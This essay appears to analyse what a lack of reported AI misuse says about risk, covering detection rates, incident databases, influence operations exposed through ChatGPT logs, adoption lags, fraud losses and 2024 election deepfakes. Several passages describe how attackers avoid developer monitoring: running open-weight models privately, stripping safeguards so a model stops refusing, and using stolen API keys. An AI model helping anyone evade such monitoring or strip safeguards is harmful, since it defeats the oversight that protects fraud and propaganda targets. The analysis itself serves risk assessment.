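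The quiet after GPT-2's release was fair evidence that low-skilled users were not seriously misusing it. These users ask each other for help on public forums, and they had discussed GPT-2 in the spring. If many of them had got a malicious tool working, some would probably have shared it or boasted about it. If monitoring had a 60 percent chance of finding serious misuse by this group when it existed, then finding none should lower an estimated 50 percent probability of such misuse to about 29 percent. Solaiman and colleagues likewise wrote that threats from the lower tiers were less immediate than they had thought.

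The same forums were unlikely to reveal misuse by states. If the monitoring had a 5 percent chance of detecting a state's misuse, finding none would lower a 50 percent belief that a state had misused the model only to 49 percent. The threat analysts' 2020 assessment deserves more weight than the forum monitoring because they study state operations professionally. But they could compare only the operations they knew about, and an operation that switched from human writers to GPT-2 might have looked much the same to outsiders. This gap was serious because Solaiman and colleagues thought top-tier groups were the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse the model.

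The quiet after GPT-2's release was almost no evidence about the risk from its successors. The people watching for misuse had identified the weaknesses that made GPT-2 unattractive to attackers, and developers were trying hardest to fix those same weaknesses. People who cite GPT-2 as a false alarm can safely say that amateurs did little harm with GPT-2 itself, but they would need a separate argument to reach any conclusion about a model that writes reliably and follows instructions.

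### Adding detection to the arithmetic

In the formula exp(−λT), λ counted only the incidents that would come to light. To separate what happens from what people see, let λ now be the rate of all incidents and d the detection probability. If each incident comes to light independently with probability d, visible incidents arrive at the rate dλ, and the chance of seeing none in T years is

exp(−dλT)

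A harm that happens once a year but is detected only one time in ten has the same dλ, 0.1, as a harm that happens once a decade and is always detected. The chance of a quiet year is 0.90 in both cases, so a quiet year gives the same evidence about each.

The rule of three changes in the same way. The highest rate that a quiet period leaves open becomes 3/(dT).

| Detection probability | Chance of a quiet year at one incident a year | Highest yearly rate that one quiet year leaves open |
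|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 300 |

Usually nobody knows d, and plugging in a best guess overstates the evidence from a quiet period. Suppose a model would lead to three incidents a year, and an analyst thinks it equally likely that investigators would see all of them or only one in a hundred. Using the average detection probability, about 0.5, gives a 22 percent chance of a quiet year. But the chance is 5 percent if investigators see everything and 97 percent if they see one in a hundred, so the correct figure is the average of those two, 51 percent. If the incidents are happening, a quiet year makes it about 95 percent likely that investigators see only one in a hundred.

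### What incident databases miss

Looking at how incidents reach the public record gives some sense of d. Two of the best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit news articles and other documents, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news stories. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues examined both collections for *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), the volunteer database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's held 9,218.

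Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six stages. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognize that AI was involved, and someone has to make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. Losses compound across the stages, so if 80 percent of incidents get through each one, only 26 percent end up in the database. If half get through each one, fewer than 2 percent do.

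Incident databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic events with an English-speaking victim and least likely to record slow or diffuse harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives dependency and subtle persuasion as examples of harms that rarely produce an event anyone could report. Mengesha and colleagues put terrorism somewhere in the middle, because authorities may suppress cases for national security reasons. Databases also over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors. An empty record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a little-known developer's model than for ChatGPT.

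Fraud is one of the few areas with an estimate of how many victims come forward. Surveys of American consumers between 2005 and 2017 suggest that about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organization. In 2025 the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about "pig butchering", a scam in which criminals build a victim's trust before luring them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. If the 4.8 percent rate applies, the real number of victims was over a million. It may not apply, since people who lose their savings are probably more likely to complain than people who lose fifty dollars.

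Even victims who complain may not know that AI was involved. Only about 4,400 of the roughly 73,000 investment fraud complaints that year mentioned it, and Mengesha and colleagues think the true share was probably higher. Someone who has been exchanging affectionate messages with a stranger has no easy way to tell whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Databases can also overcount. The OECD's monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a story that stays in the news for months may appear as several incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. They also made a rough estimate from OpenAI's published figures that chatbots had responded in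 this way in about 4 million American conversations that year. Most of those conversations presumably led to no injury that a journalist could report, so the two numbers measure different things, and the second could not have been estimated from the first.

The value of d also changes over time, so incident counts from different years aren't directly comparable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, notes that incident reports increase when the public pays more attention to AI. Later, as the technology becomes routine, each incident may attract less coverage. If newspapers go from reporting one incident in ten to one in twenty, the count halves even if AI has become no safer.

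Changes in who supplies the data can have the same effect. Verizon, a telecommunications company, publishes an annual analysis of data breaches based on records from police, insurers, security firms and others. Recorded breaches at financial companies with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 in the year ending October 2024 to 50 in the year ending October 2025. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organizations contributed data. Over the same period, recorded breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and the company's size was unknown in about 70 percent of them. The fall at large companies therefore doesn't show that AI had not helped hackers attack banks.

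Nearly all the incidents recorded at large financial companies were successful breaches, probably because the companies deal with failed attacks internally and tell nobody. This makes it hard to learn about rare disasters by counting failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues classified the trend in AI-enabled attacks on these companies as unknown.

Better records exist, but most are private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect detailed data about their own systems, while public databases depend on what somebody has published or volunteered. New laws will change this only a little. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving some systems, but it doesn't require regulators to publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of developers and the most serious events, and it doesn't require public disclosure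 either. For now, the accumulated data reflect how people report incidents more than what happens, as Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) observe in *From Incidents to Insights*.

### Language models in influence operations

Since early 2024 OpenAI has published regular reports on people it has banned for misusing its models. The reports show that covert influence operations, including some with apparent links to governments, use language models, a fact that watching forums could not establish.

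Most attackers use AI models to do familiar things faster. Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, said in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) that the company mostly saw attackers improving their existing tactics. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reported that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the use of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described an elaborate fake think tank, supposedly based in Israel, that appeared to have reached relatively few people.

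The two operations that OpenAI exposed on October 8, 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* had more success. In one, Russian operators ran a research center in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators forged supposedly leaked documents with ChatGPT's help and had it write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the campaign's false claims spread so far that officials denied them. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on its impact scale, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

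The other operation was Iranian. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The earliest article OpenAI identified dates from July 2025, about fifteen months before the company's announcement. Until then, readers could see the articles but had no reason to count them as AI misuse.

OpenAI wrote that both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. On this evidence, fears that language models would transform propaganda have not come true so far. But the evidence includes only operations that somebody found, so what we can conclude from it depends on how they were found.

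The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. The reports exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). The Iranian operators also drafted internal reports with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had earlier described accounts whose users asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, which revealed how they tried to keep their operation secure.

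A Chinese case from February is the clearest example. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The reports described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. If the user had edited the reports by hand, OpenAI might have recorded only the refused request.

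This sort of evidence is also weak because it comes from the operators' own accounts of their work, and people reporting to a boss have an incentive to exaggerate. In the same publication, OpenAI described a Cambodian scam network whose messages suggested earnings of thousands of dollars a day, but said it could not verify the claim.

### What investigators can see of each kind of model

Even investigators with access to a hosted model's logs can find misuse hard to recognize. A request to translate a paragraph looks innocent by itself, so OpenAI's investigators say in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that they look for patterns of behavior instead of judging single exchanges. Attackers may also use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a hacker who stole a victim's key for accessing AI models and used it for about three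 weeks to attack other organizations.

Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic says that its report covers the most notable cases it has found, not typical ones, so nobody can use them to calculate a rate of misuse. Anthropic also reports that from December 2025 to August 2026 it found only one case of misuse of its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. That case involved distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers. This finding deserves more weight than OpenAI's finding about GPT-2, because Anthropic could examine how people were using the models. However, the models' strong safeguards may explain why Anthropic found so little misuse, in which case the finding would be a poor guide to what would happen without them.

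Developers of open-weight models lose this view of how their models are used, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The authors work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

| Source of evidence | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own computers |
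|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | The developer can log and search them | Only the user has them, unless police seize the computers or someone leaks them |
| Accounts | The developer can link and ban them | The user needs no account |
| Labels in generated text and images | The developer can add them | The user can remove them |
| Traces on a victim's systems | Investigators can check them against the developer's logs | Investigators may not be able to tell which model was involved, if any |
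| Forums and victims' complaints | Available if people talk | Available if people talk |

Forensics can sometimes help where there are no logs. In 2025 Google's threat analysts found malware that used language models while it was running, which leaves traces an investigator can find. If a model only helped write the malware, there may be no such traces. Companies that host open-weight models could keep logs, but a user who wants to avoid attention can go elsewhere.

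The difference in visibility can make an open-weight model look safer than a hosted one. Suppose the developer of a hosted model reports fifty cases of misuse in a year and nobody reports any for a similar open-weight model. The reason may be that misuse of the hosted model was better investigated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that, among companies that host models, those that invest more in detection find more violations. A developer could therefore keep its record clean by not looking for misuse.

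Tse and colleagues think the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify. This is only partly reassuring, since these attackers are fewer but are also the ones investigators are least likely to see. The protection also weakens over time, because a well-resourced group can remove a model's safeguards and pass the altered version on to others.

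### When the hidden cases are different

Cases often stay hidden because the people behind them are more careful or more skilled than those behind the visible cases, so low detection is hard to correct for. If the hidden cases resembled the visible ones, an analyst who knew that one case in ten came to light could multiply by ten.

Suppose that a model leads to nine attacks a year by amateurs and one by professionals, and that investigators discover half of the amateurs' attacks but only one in fifty of the professionals'. They would discover four or five amateur attacks in an average year, and the chance of discovering none would be about 1 percent. A year with no discovered attacks is therefore strong evidence that amateurs are not attacking at that rate, but it is almost no evidence about professionals, because investigators would have a 98 percent chance of missing one professional attack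 a year. An analyst who applied the average detection rate for all attacks, about 45 percent, to the professionals would put that chance at 64 percent and find the quiet year much more reassuring than it should be. If professionals do most of the damage, the analyst could greatly underestimate the risk.

The influence operations that OpenAI found may be unrepresentative, because their operators sent incriminating documents to an American company that was looking for people like them. A more disciplined group would write its memos without AI or use a model on its own computers. Banning accounts and refusing requests may also push attackers toward tools that nobody monitors. These measures can still be worthwhile, because they slow attackers down and may leave them with a worse model, but they make a later quiet period harder to interpret.

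Attackers who use several models give investigators more chances to catch them. Axios reported that some Chinese-language accounts had used ChatGPT to refine phishing tools that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI also confirmed that it had banned a group that Anthropic had flagged separately. Investigators can use such overlaps to estimate how many groups neither company has found. This technique is called capture–recapture, and epidemiologists apply it to patient records. Suppose one company finds 20 groups, another finds 15, and 5 groups are on both lists. The first company has then found a third of the second company's groups. If it has also found a third of all groups, there are 60 in total. The two lists contain 30 different groups, so 30 remain undiscovered.

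The estimate assumes that every group is equally likely to appear on a list. Careless groups are more likely to appear on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. A group that uses only downloaded models cannot appear on either list, so the estimate leaves it out.

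## Adoption lags between release and misuse

Misuse can also be missing from the public record because too little time has passed for it to appear. The Iranian operation with the invented journalists ran for more than a year before OpenAI exposed it, and its operators must have spent some time preparing. The adoption lag is the delay between a capability becoming available and its harmful use becoming publicly known. If the lag is long, the first months after a release will probably be quiet even if the model is dangerous.

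### The steps from release to a reported case

Before a gang can use a new voice-cloning model to defraud people over the phone, someone in the gang has to hear about the model, and someone has to build an interface its callers can use. The gang then has to fit the tool into an operation that already has scripts, target lists and ways of moving money. The fraud itself may take weeks or months. Afterwards, a victim has to notice the theft and report it, and someone has to establish that the voice was artificial.

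Cheaper and more autonomous models shorten some of these steps much more than others.

| Step | What better models change | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Very little | News, forums and word of mouth |
| A usable interface | A lot, since AI can write the software | Someone has to see a use for it |
| Fitting the tool into an operation | Some of the technical work | Habits, trust, and agreement among partners |
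| The act | Writing, coding and conversation | Winning over victims, moving money, avoiding arrest |
| Discovery | Nothing, or they delay it by making better fakes | Victims and investigators |
| Attribution to AI | Nothing, or they make it harder | Forensic work and record-keeping |

A product's interface can slow its adoption even when the product is free and popular. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an example. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model for users automatically.

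Fitting a new tool into a criminal business takes time. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, examined 97,895 AI-related discussions started on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools, because most cybercrime already runs on ready-made scripts that are easier to use. The main gains went to businesses that were already highly automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Even there, people did a lot by hand, rewriting the text and introducing automated posts slowly so that the platforms wouldn't ban them. A better model would save them the rewriting, but they would still have to worry about bans.

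Specialization also slows adoption, since the people who learn about a tool are often not the people who could use it. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large darknet forum, and sorted them into six stages running from hacking skills to money laundering. About 72 percent of the 50,761 accounts posted in only one stage. The community on bank attacks and the one on money laundering shared 259 users, compared with about 890 expected by chance.

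The last step can take years for purely bureaucratic reasons. In 2023 and 2024, the FBI did not record whether complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center involved AI, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Its first annual count of AI-related complaints covers 2025 and came out in April 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

### Adding the lag to the arithmetic

Suppose that from the day of release, people begin projects to misuse a model at an average rate of λ a year, and that each project takes m years on average to surface. The simplest assumption is an exponential lag, which means that a hidden project is as likely to surface next week as in any other week, however long it has been hidden. By time T, a project that began at time s has had T − s years to surface, so the chance that it has done so is

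1 − exp(−(T − s)/m)

Adding this up over every possible starting time between 0 and T gives the number of visible cases to expect:

λ[T − m(1 − exp(−T/m))]

The chance of seeing none is e raised to minus that number, as before. This assumes that λ counts only projects that will eventually surface. If λ includes some that never will, the formula uses λ times the detection probability in place of λ.

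If a model leads to two cases of misuse a year, with an average lag of 18 months, then T is 0.5 and m is 1.5 for the first six months. The expected number of visible cases in that period is 2 × [0.5 − 1.5 × (1 − 0.717)], or 0.15, although one project has probably begun.

| Length of quiet | Visible cases to expect | Chance of quiet with the lag | Chance of quiet with no lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
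| One year | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Two years | 1.79 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Three years | 3.41 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

Someone who starts with even odds that the model is dangerous in this way should still put the probability at 46 percent after six quiet months, but at only 3 percent after three quiet years. A lag can therefore explain an early absence of cases, but not one that lasts much longer than the lag. When T is large, the expected number of cases is close to λ(T − m), so the lag cancels only about m years of observation. With an 18-month lag, six quiet months provide as much evidence as about four quiet weeks would without a lag, and three quiet years provide as much as about twenty months.

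The exponential assumption can overstate how much we can learn from early quiet, because it implies that a few projects surface almost at once. Suppose the lag instead consists of six consecutive steps averaging three months each. The average total is still 18 months, but hardly any project gets through all six steps quickly. The chance of six quiet months rises to 0.997, while the chance of three quiet years is still only 0.05.

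As with a rising risk, the warner has to commit to an average lag in advance, preferably one based on how long similar misuse took in the past. If the warner settles on an average of ten years only after three quiet years, the calculated probability of those quiet years rises to 0.44.

### Lags that have dates

AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery has one of the shortest measured lags. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, in August 2022. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such imagery and gets it removed, began monitoring AI early in 2023. Its analysts saw the first examples that spring, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The measured lag is about eight months, but the real one may have been shorter because the IWF had been monitoring for only a few months.

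Large numbers took longer to appear. The number of AI-related reports the IWF could act on rose 380 percent in 2024. It identified 13 AI-generated videos that year and 3,443 the next. At the end of 2024, the video figures would have looked close to a quiet period. Video generators also improved a great deal between the two counts, so the jump reflects better tools as well as slow adoption.

How steep the rise looks depends on what is counted. The total number of AI-generated images and videos grew by only 14 percent in 2025, to 8,029, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Combined with the video figures, this implies that still images fell by about a third. Reports containing such material, however, rose from 193 to 491, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

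This misuse probably surfaced quickly because an offender can make the images alone, without the slow steps of recruiting partners, deceiving a victim or moving money, and because the IWF's analysts were looking for such images.

Fraud has more steps, and the dates from Dread suggest a longer lag. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, mentions of AI across the nine communities rose from 1.4 to 29 a month. Most were in the hacking community, which took up the subject immediately. The community for attacks on banks first mentioned AI in May 2024, about 18 months after the release, and the laundering community in February 2025, about 27 months after.

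These two dates are weaker evidence than they look. Sundriyal and colleagues found only three mentions in the banking community and five in the laundering community. If three mentions fell at random over the 38 months after ChatGPT's release, the first 18 months would contain none of them about 15 percent of the time. The five laundering mentions were all comments and could have come from a single conversation. Forum mentions are also a poor measure of use, since people who successfully rob banks have little reason to describe their methods there.

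The adoption lag for coding assistants depends heavily on which release it is measured from. Hughes and colleagues extended their data to July 2026 and found that mass adoption of Anthropic's Claude for coding began on the forums in January 2026. That was more than three years after the release of ChatGPT, which could already write simple programs, but only about two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, one of the first models that could work on software for long stretches without help. Legitimate programmers took up the new tools at about the same time. This suggests that forum users had mostly been waiting for a tool that worked well enough and adopted it quickly once it arrived. A long lag after a mediocre model may therefore be a poor guide to how soon a better one will be misused.

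Voice cloning has no clear adoption date because it may not yet be routine in fraud. Forum users were discussing the technology before ChatGPT was released. In early 2025 one described answering messages with a live cloned voice to win people's trust, but Hughes and colleagues found that most talk of deepfakes in commercial fraud was speculation. For 2025, the FBI recorded just over $5 million in losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, often with a cloned voice. This was about 0.02 percent of all reported losses. The true figure is probably much higher, but even a figure a hundred times larger would equal only about 2 percent of reported losses.

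### The argument from slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the best-known case for long lags. It predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. It distinguishes four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organizations and laws change to make full use of them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model does little to speed up the last two. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone involved knows the drawbacks of the delay.

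Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion", even though anyone can now use a new model on the day it comes out. ChatGPT apparently reached 100 million users in two months but took about another year to reach 200 million, and having an account is very different from reorganizing one's work. They concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They also say their forecast doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down, so a disappointing or impressive new model shouldn't change anyone's mind about it.

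Criminals could adopt new technology faster than hospitals and airports do, because they have no regulators to satisfy and no liability insurance, and a gang of five can change its methods in an afternoon. But most of their experiments fail before they grow, and they lack much of what helps ordinary companies adopt technology. Hughes and colleagues point out that criminal start-ups have no outside investors and poor access to reliable information, and lose skilled people to arrest and to well-paid legal jobs.

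A more serious limit on the diffusion argument is that it describes the typical user, while a quiet period ends with the first visible case. Suppose that 100 groups a year begin trying to misuse a model, and that the average lag is ten years. By the formula, about five cases should surface in the first year, and the chance of a completely quiet year is less than 1 percent. Slow diffusion is a good explanation for why AI has not transformed crime, but it can explain a complete absence of cases only if few people are trying or almost nobody can get through the steps quickly.

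### Attackers who can already reach their goals

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and cybersecurity, gave a different reason to expect gradual adoption. Attackers have used chatbots that write like people, voices that sound like people and convincing deepfakes far less than the most alarming forecasts suggested, even though all three are nearly free and need no special skill. Many commentators assumed that a model with an exceptional ability to find software flaws would cause a matching surge in attacks. Saxe replied in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that if capabilities worked that way, these other tools should already have caused similar surges.

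Saxe's explanation is that attackers pursue goals such as money or secrets in the easiest way they can. Most can already get what they want by sending fraudulent emails, trying stolen passwords, or exploiting known flaws that companies haven't fixed, so they have little need for a tool that discovers new flaws. Using a new flaw against a real target also takes more skill and equipment than sending better emails, so Saxe expected adoption to be slower still. Even so, Saxe wrote that adoption might be on a "slow rising exponential".

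Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, reach a much more worrying conclusion from some of the same facts. They agree that easy targets are plentiful. In a British government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication. Most companies still escape serious attack, so something other than a shortage of targets must be limiting the number of attacks. Murphy and Stone think it is the supply of skilled people, who are needed to choose the target, get in and move through an unfamiliar network. AI that could replace those people would make it worthwhile to attack companies that criminals now ignore, and Murphy and Stone expected a dramatic increase in attacks in the near future.

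The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Saxe is right that a flaw-finding tool does little for a criminal who already has enough known flaws to exploit, but that criminal might still want AI agents that can do the work of a hundred assistants. The disagreement is over how soon AI can do the whole job and how soon criminals will let it. Up to the end of 2025, evidence from the forums supported Saxe. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion there of AI agents running the routine work behind cybercrime, such as managing servers or cashing out. If many people were using agents this way, they would have expected guides and paid services to have appeared by then, though they could not rule out private use by established groups.

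### What reported fraud losses show

A reader of Saxe's essay objected that the surge had arrived. Americans reported losing $4.2 billion in 2020 and $20.9 billion in 2025, which the reader described as fairly steady growth of 20 to 30 percent a year. The FBI's figures confirm the two totals but not the steady growth.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
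| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Losses grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of 2022. Growth averaged about 57 percent a year before its release and about 27 percent a year afterwards, so the totals contain no obvious break that AI would explain. AI could still have had an effect, because growth might have slowed even more without it, and the two largest increases in dollars came in 2024 and 2025.

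These figures also reflect many things besides AI. They cover all internet crime reported to the center, of which fraud made up 85 percent in 2025, and they rise if more victims come forward. More than half of the 2025 losses, $11.4 billion, involved cryptocurrency. Fake cryptocurrency investments alone accounted for $7.2 billion, and the FBI attributes these scams largely to criminal organizations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them. AI may well help those workers write to more victims in better English, but forced labor and easy international payments would have made the scams profitable anyway.

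The FBI counted $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025, or 4.3 percent of total losses. About $632 million of that came from investment scams. A complaint is labeled AI-related if the information in it refers to AI at all. The count therefore leaves out victims who never suspected AI, and it probably includes some who suspected it wrongly or who lost money on a fake AI product. There are no figures for 2023 or 2024, so the count can't show a trend.

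The loss data show that online fraud hasn't been quiet since chatbots arrived, but they fit gradual adoption about as well as they fit a larger effect that victims couldn't see.

### Whether GLM-5.2 removed the friction

Later in 2026 Saxe became much more alarmed because of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI that many users rated close to the best hosted models at coding. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers had held back from using capable AI agents partly because the agents' developers logged everything. Even an attacker who got past the safeguards risked exposing targets and methods to investigators later, which Saxe compared to "hiding in a panopticon". But an attacker could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight high-end chips and easily train it to stop refusing requests. Saxe expected a black market in access to such models and thought attackers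 would probably have their own breakthrough in automation that year.

Despite their different tones, both essays treat Mythos's skill at finding flaws as a smaller danger than most people believed. The earlier one raises the question of which attackers a new model would help and what else was holding them back. The later one's answer is that no single task holds most of them back, but that a private agent able to help with every task could change their work completely. This is close to Murphy and Stone's view.

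The forecast of rapid change is harder to reconcile with the earlier essay. Saxe argued there that even free, easy tools spread slowly among attackers, and listed culture and organization among the possible barriers. Publishing a model's weights removes neither. If cheap voice cloning did not produce a wave of fraud within a few years, it is not clear why a model that needs eight expensive chips would produce a wave of hacking within months. The forecast follows only if logging was the main thing stopping attackers who were otherwise ready.

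The evidence on whether monitoring deters misuse is mixed. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, the tool that spread fastest in 2026 was Claude, a hosted model whose developer monitors its use. Logging evidently did not deter ordinary criminals from using it for routine programming, though it may have deterred them from using it for attacks. Logging could matter far more to skilled groups with secrets to protect, but those groups rarely post on forums. A reader of the later essay, who agreed with it overall, was surprised that attackers had not done more with the DeepSeek-V4 models, which were already powerful. The reader suspected that large models were still too hard to run privately, and that attackers who rented them from another company would be monitored again.

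If Saxe is right about logging, the quiet before GLM-5.2 was partly due to attackers' fear of exposure, so it is a poor guide to what they will do with a model whose use nobody can monitor. The months after the release are not very informative either. Even if the average lag fell from 18 months to three, a model that led to two cases a year would still have a 57 percent chance of no cases in its first six months.

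## Cheap substitutes and weak demand in the 2024 election deepfakes

Poor detection and slow adoption can both hide a real danger. But sometimes a period is quiet because the marginal risk is low, meaning the new model gives attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. If anyone with ordinary editing software can make a convincing fake for a small sum, a model that makes the same fake for less adds little risk, however impressive it is.

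Cheap substitutes matter most when making the harmful product is a small part of the attacker's costs. Suppose a propagandist pays $300 for a fake video and $20,000 to show it to voters. If AI cuts the cost of the video to $1, the total falls by about 1.5 percent, which will tempt very few people who weren't already willing to pay.

Weak demand can also keep marginal risk low. Suppose the people who enjoy political falsehoods have time for 1,000 a month, and propagandists already supply 5,000. If AI doubles the supply, the audience still sees only 1,000, though AI might change which ones.

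If substitutes or weak demand explain the quiet, no surge is due later. A long lag would look the same at first, so an analyst needs separate evidence about substitutes and audience demand. The 2024 elections provided some, because political misinformation was plentiful and investigators could check how much of it relied on AI.

### The forecasts for 2024

Countries with more than half the world's population held major elections in 2024, soon after AI models became able to produce realistic text, images and voices. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying it. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says the American presidential race was supposed to be the "first AI election", and that experts warned deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud could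 flood voters.

Deepfakes did not flood the 2024 election. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, reported that viral falsehoods about vote counting, mail-in ballots and voting machines relied mostly on old techniques, such as text posts and images taken out of context. In September 2024, the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center said that AI had not "revolutionized" foreign influence operations. The operations that American agencies flagged used actors in staged videos more often than AI, although OpenAI has since exposed several that used its models.

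Narayanan and Kapoor, who made the case for slow diffusion, had predicted this outcome. When Meta released its open-weight language model LLaMA in 2023, they argued that it would not cause a tidal wave of misinformation, because AI makes false content easier to produce but not to distribute. They tested the prediction in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay on the 2024 elections published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay also describes similar fears from much earlier. In 1912, after photo retouching became common, a bill in the United States would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent. The bill died in the Senate.

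### Seventy-eight cases from WIRED's tracker

WIRED, a technology magazine, had collected known uses of AI to create political content in 2024 elections around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan judged whether the person using AI in each of the 78 entries meant to deceive. If so, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

They classified a case as deceptive if, for example, someone had made a candidate appear to say something the candidate never said. Parody and satire counted as non-deceptive, as did a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question and a candidate's open use of AI to translate a speech. By this test, 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. Campaigning was the most common non-deceptive use. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, they apparently wanted to improve their materials rather than to mislead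 voters. A California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to read out typed messages at meetings with voters.

Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used fake videos of politicians. Kapoor and Narayanan regard these as a separate problem because a more sophisticated video could well make a scam more convincing. That leaves 35 deceptive political cases.

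They estimated that hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor to produce something similar would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case. One of the videos in WIRED's collection turned out to feature a hired stage actor and no AI.

The best-known case in the United States involved Taylor Swift. Donald Trump shared images suggesting that Swift had endorsed him and that her fans were flocking to his rallies. Without AI, anyone could have added a slogan to an existing photograph of Swift, and the campaign could have handed out free "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. Two of the images were real photographs of a Trump supporter who was also a Swift fan.

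Kapoor and Narayanan also collected counts of "cheap fakes", misleading images and videos made without AI. In one Indian example, somebody cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi saying that his opponent would not win. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, found that cheap fakes were used seven times as often as AI-generated content in its collection of misinformation about the US election. A fact-checker in India reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over twenty to one.

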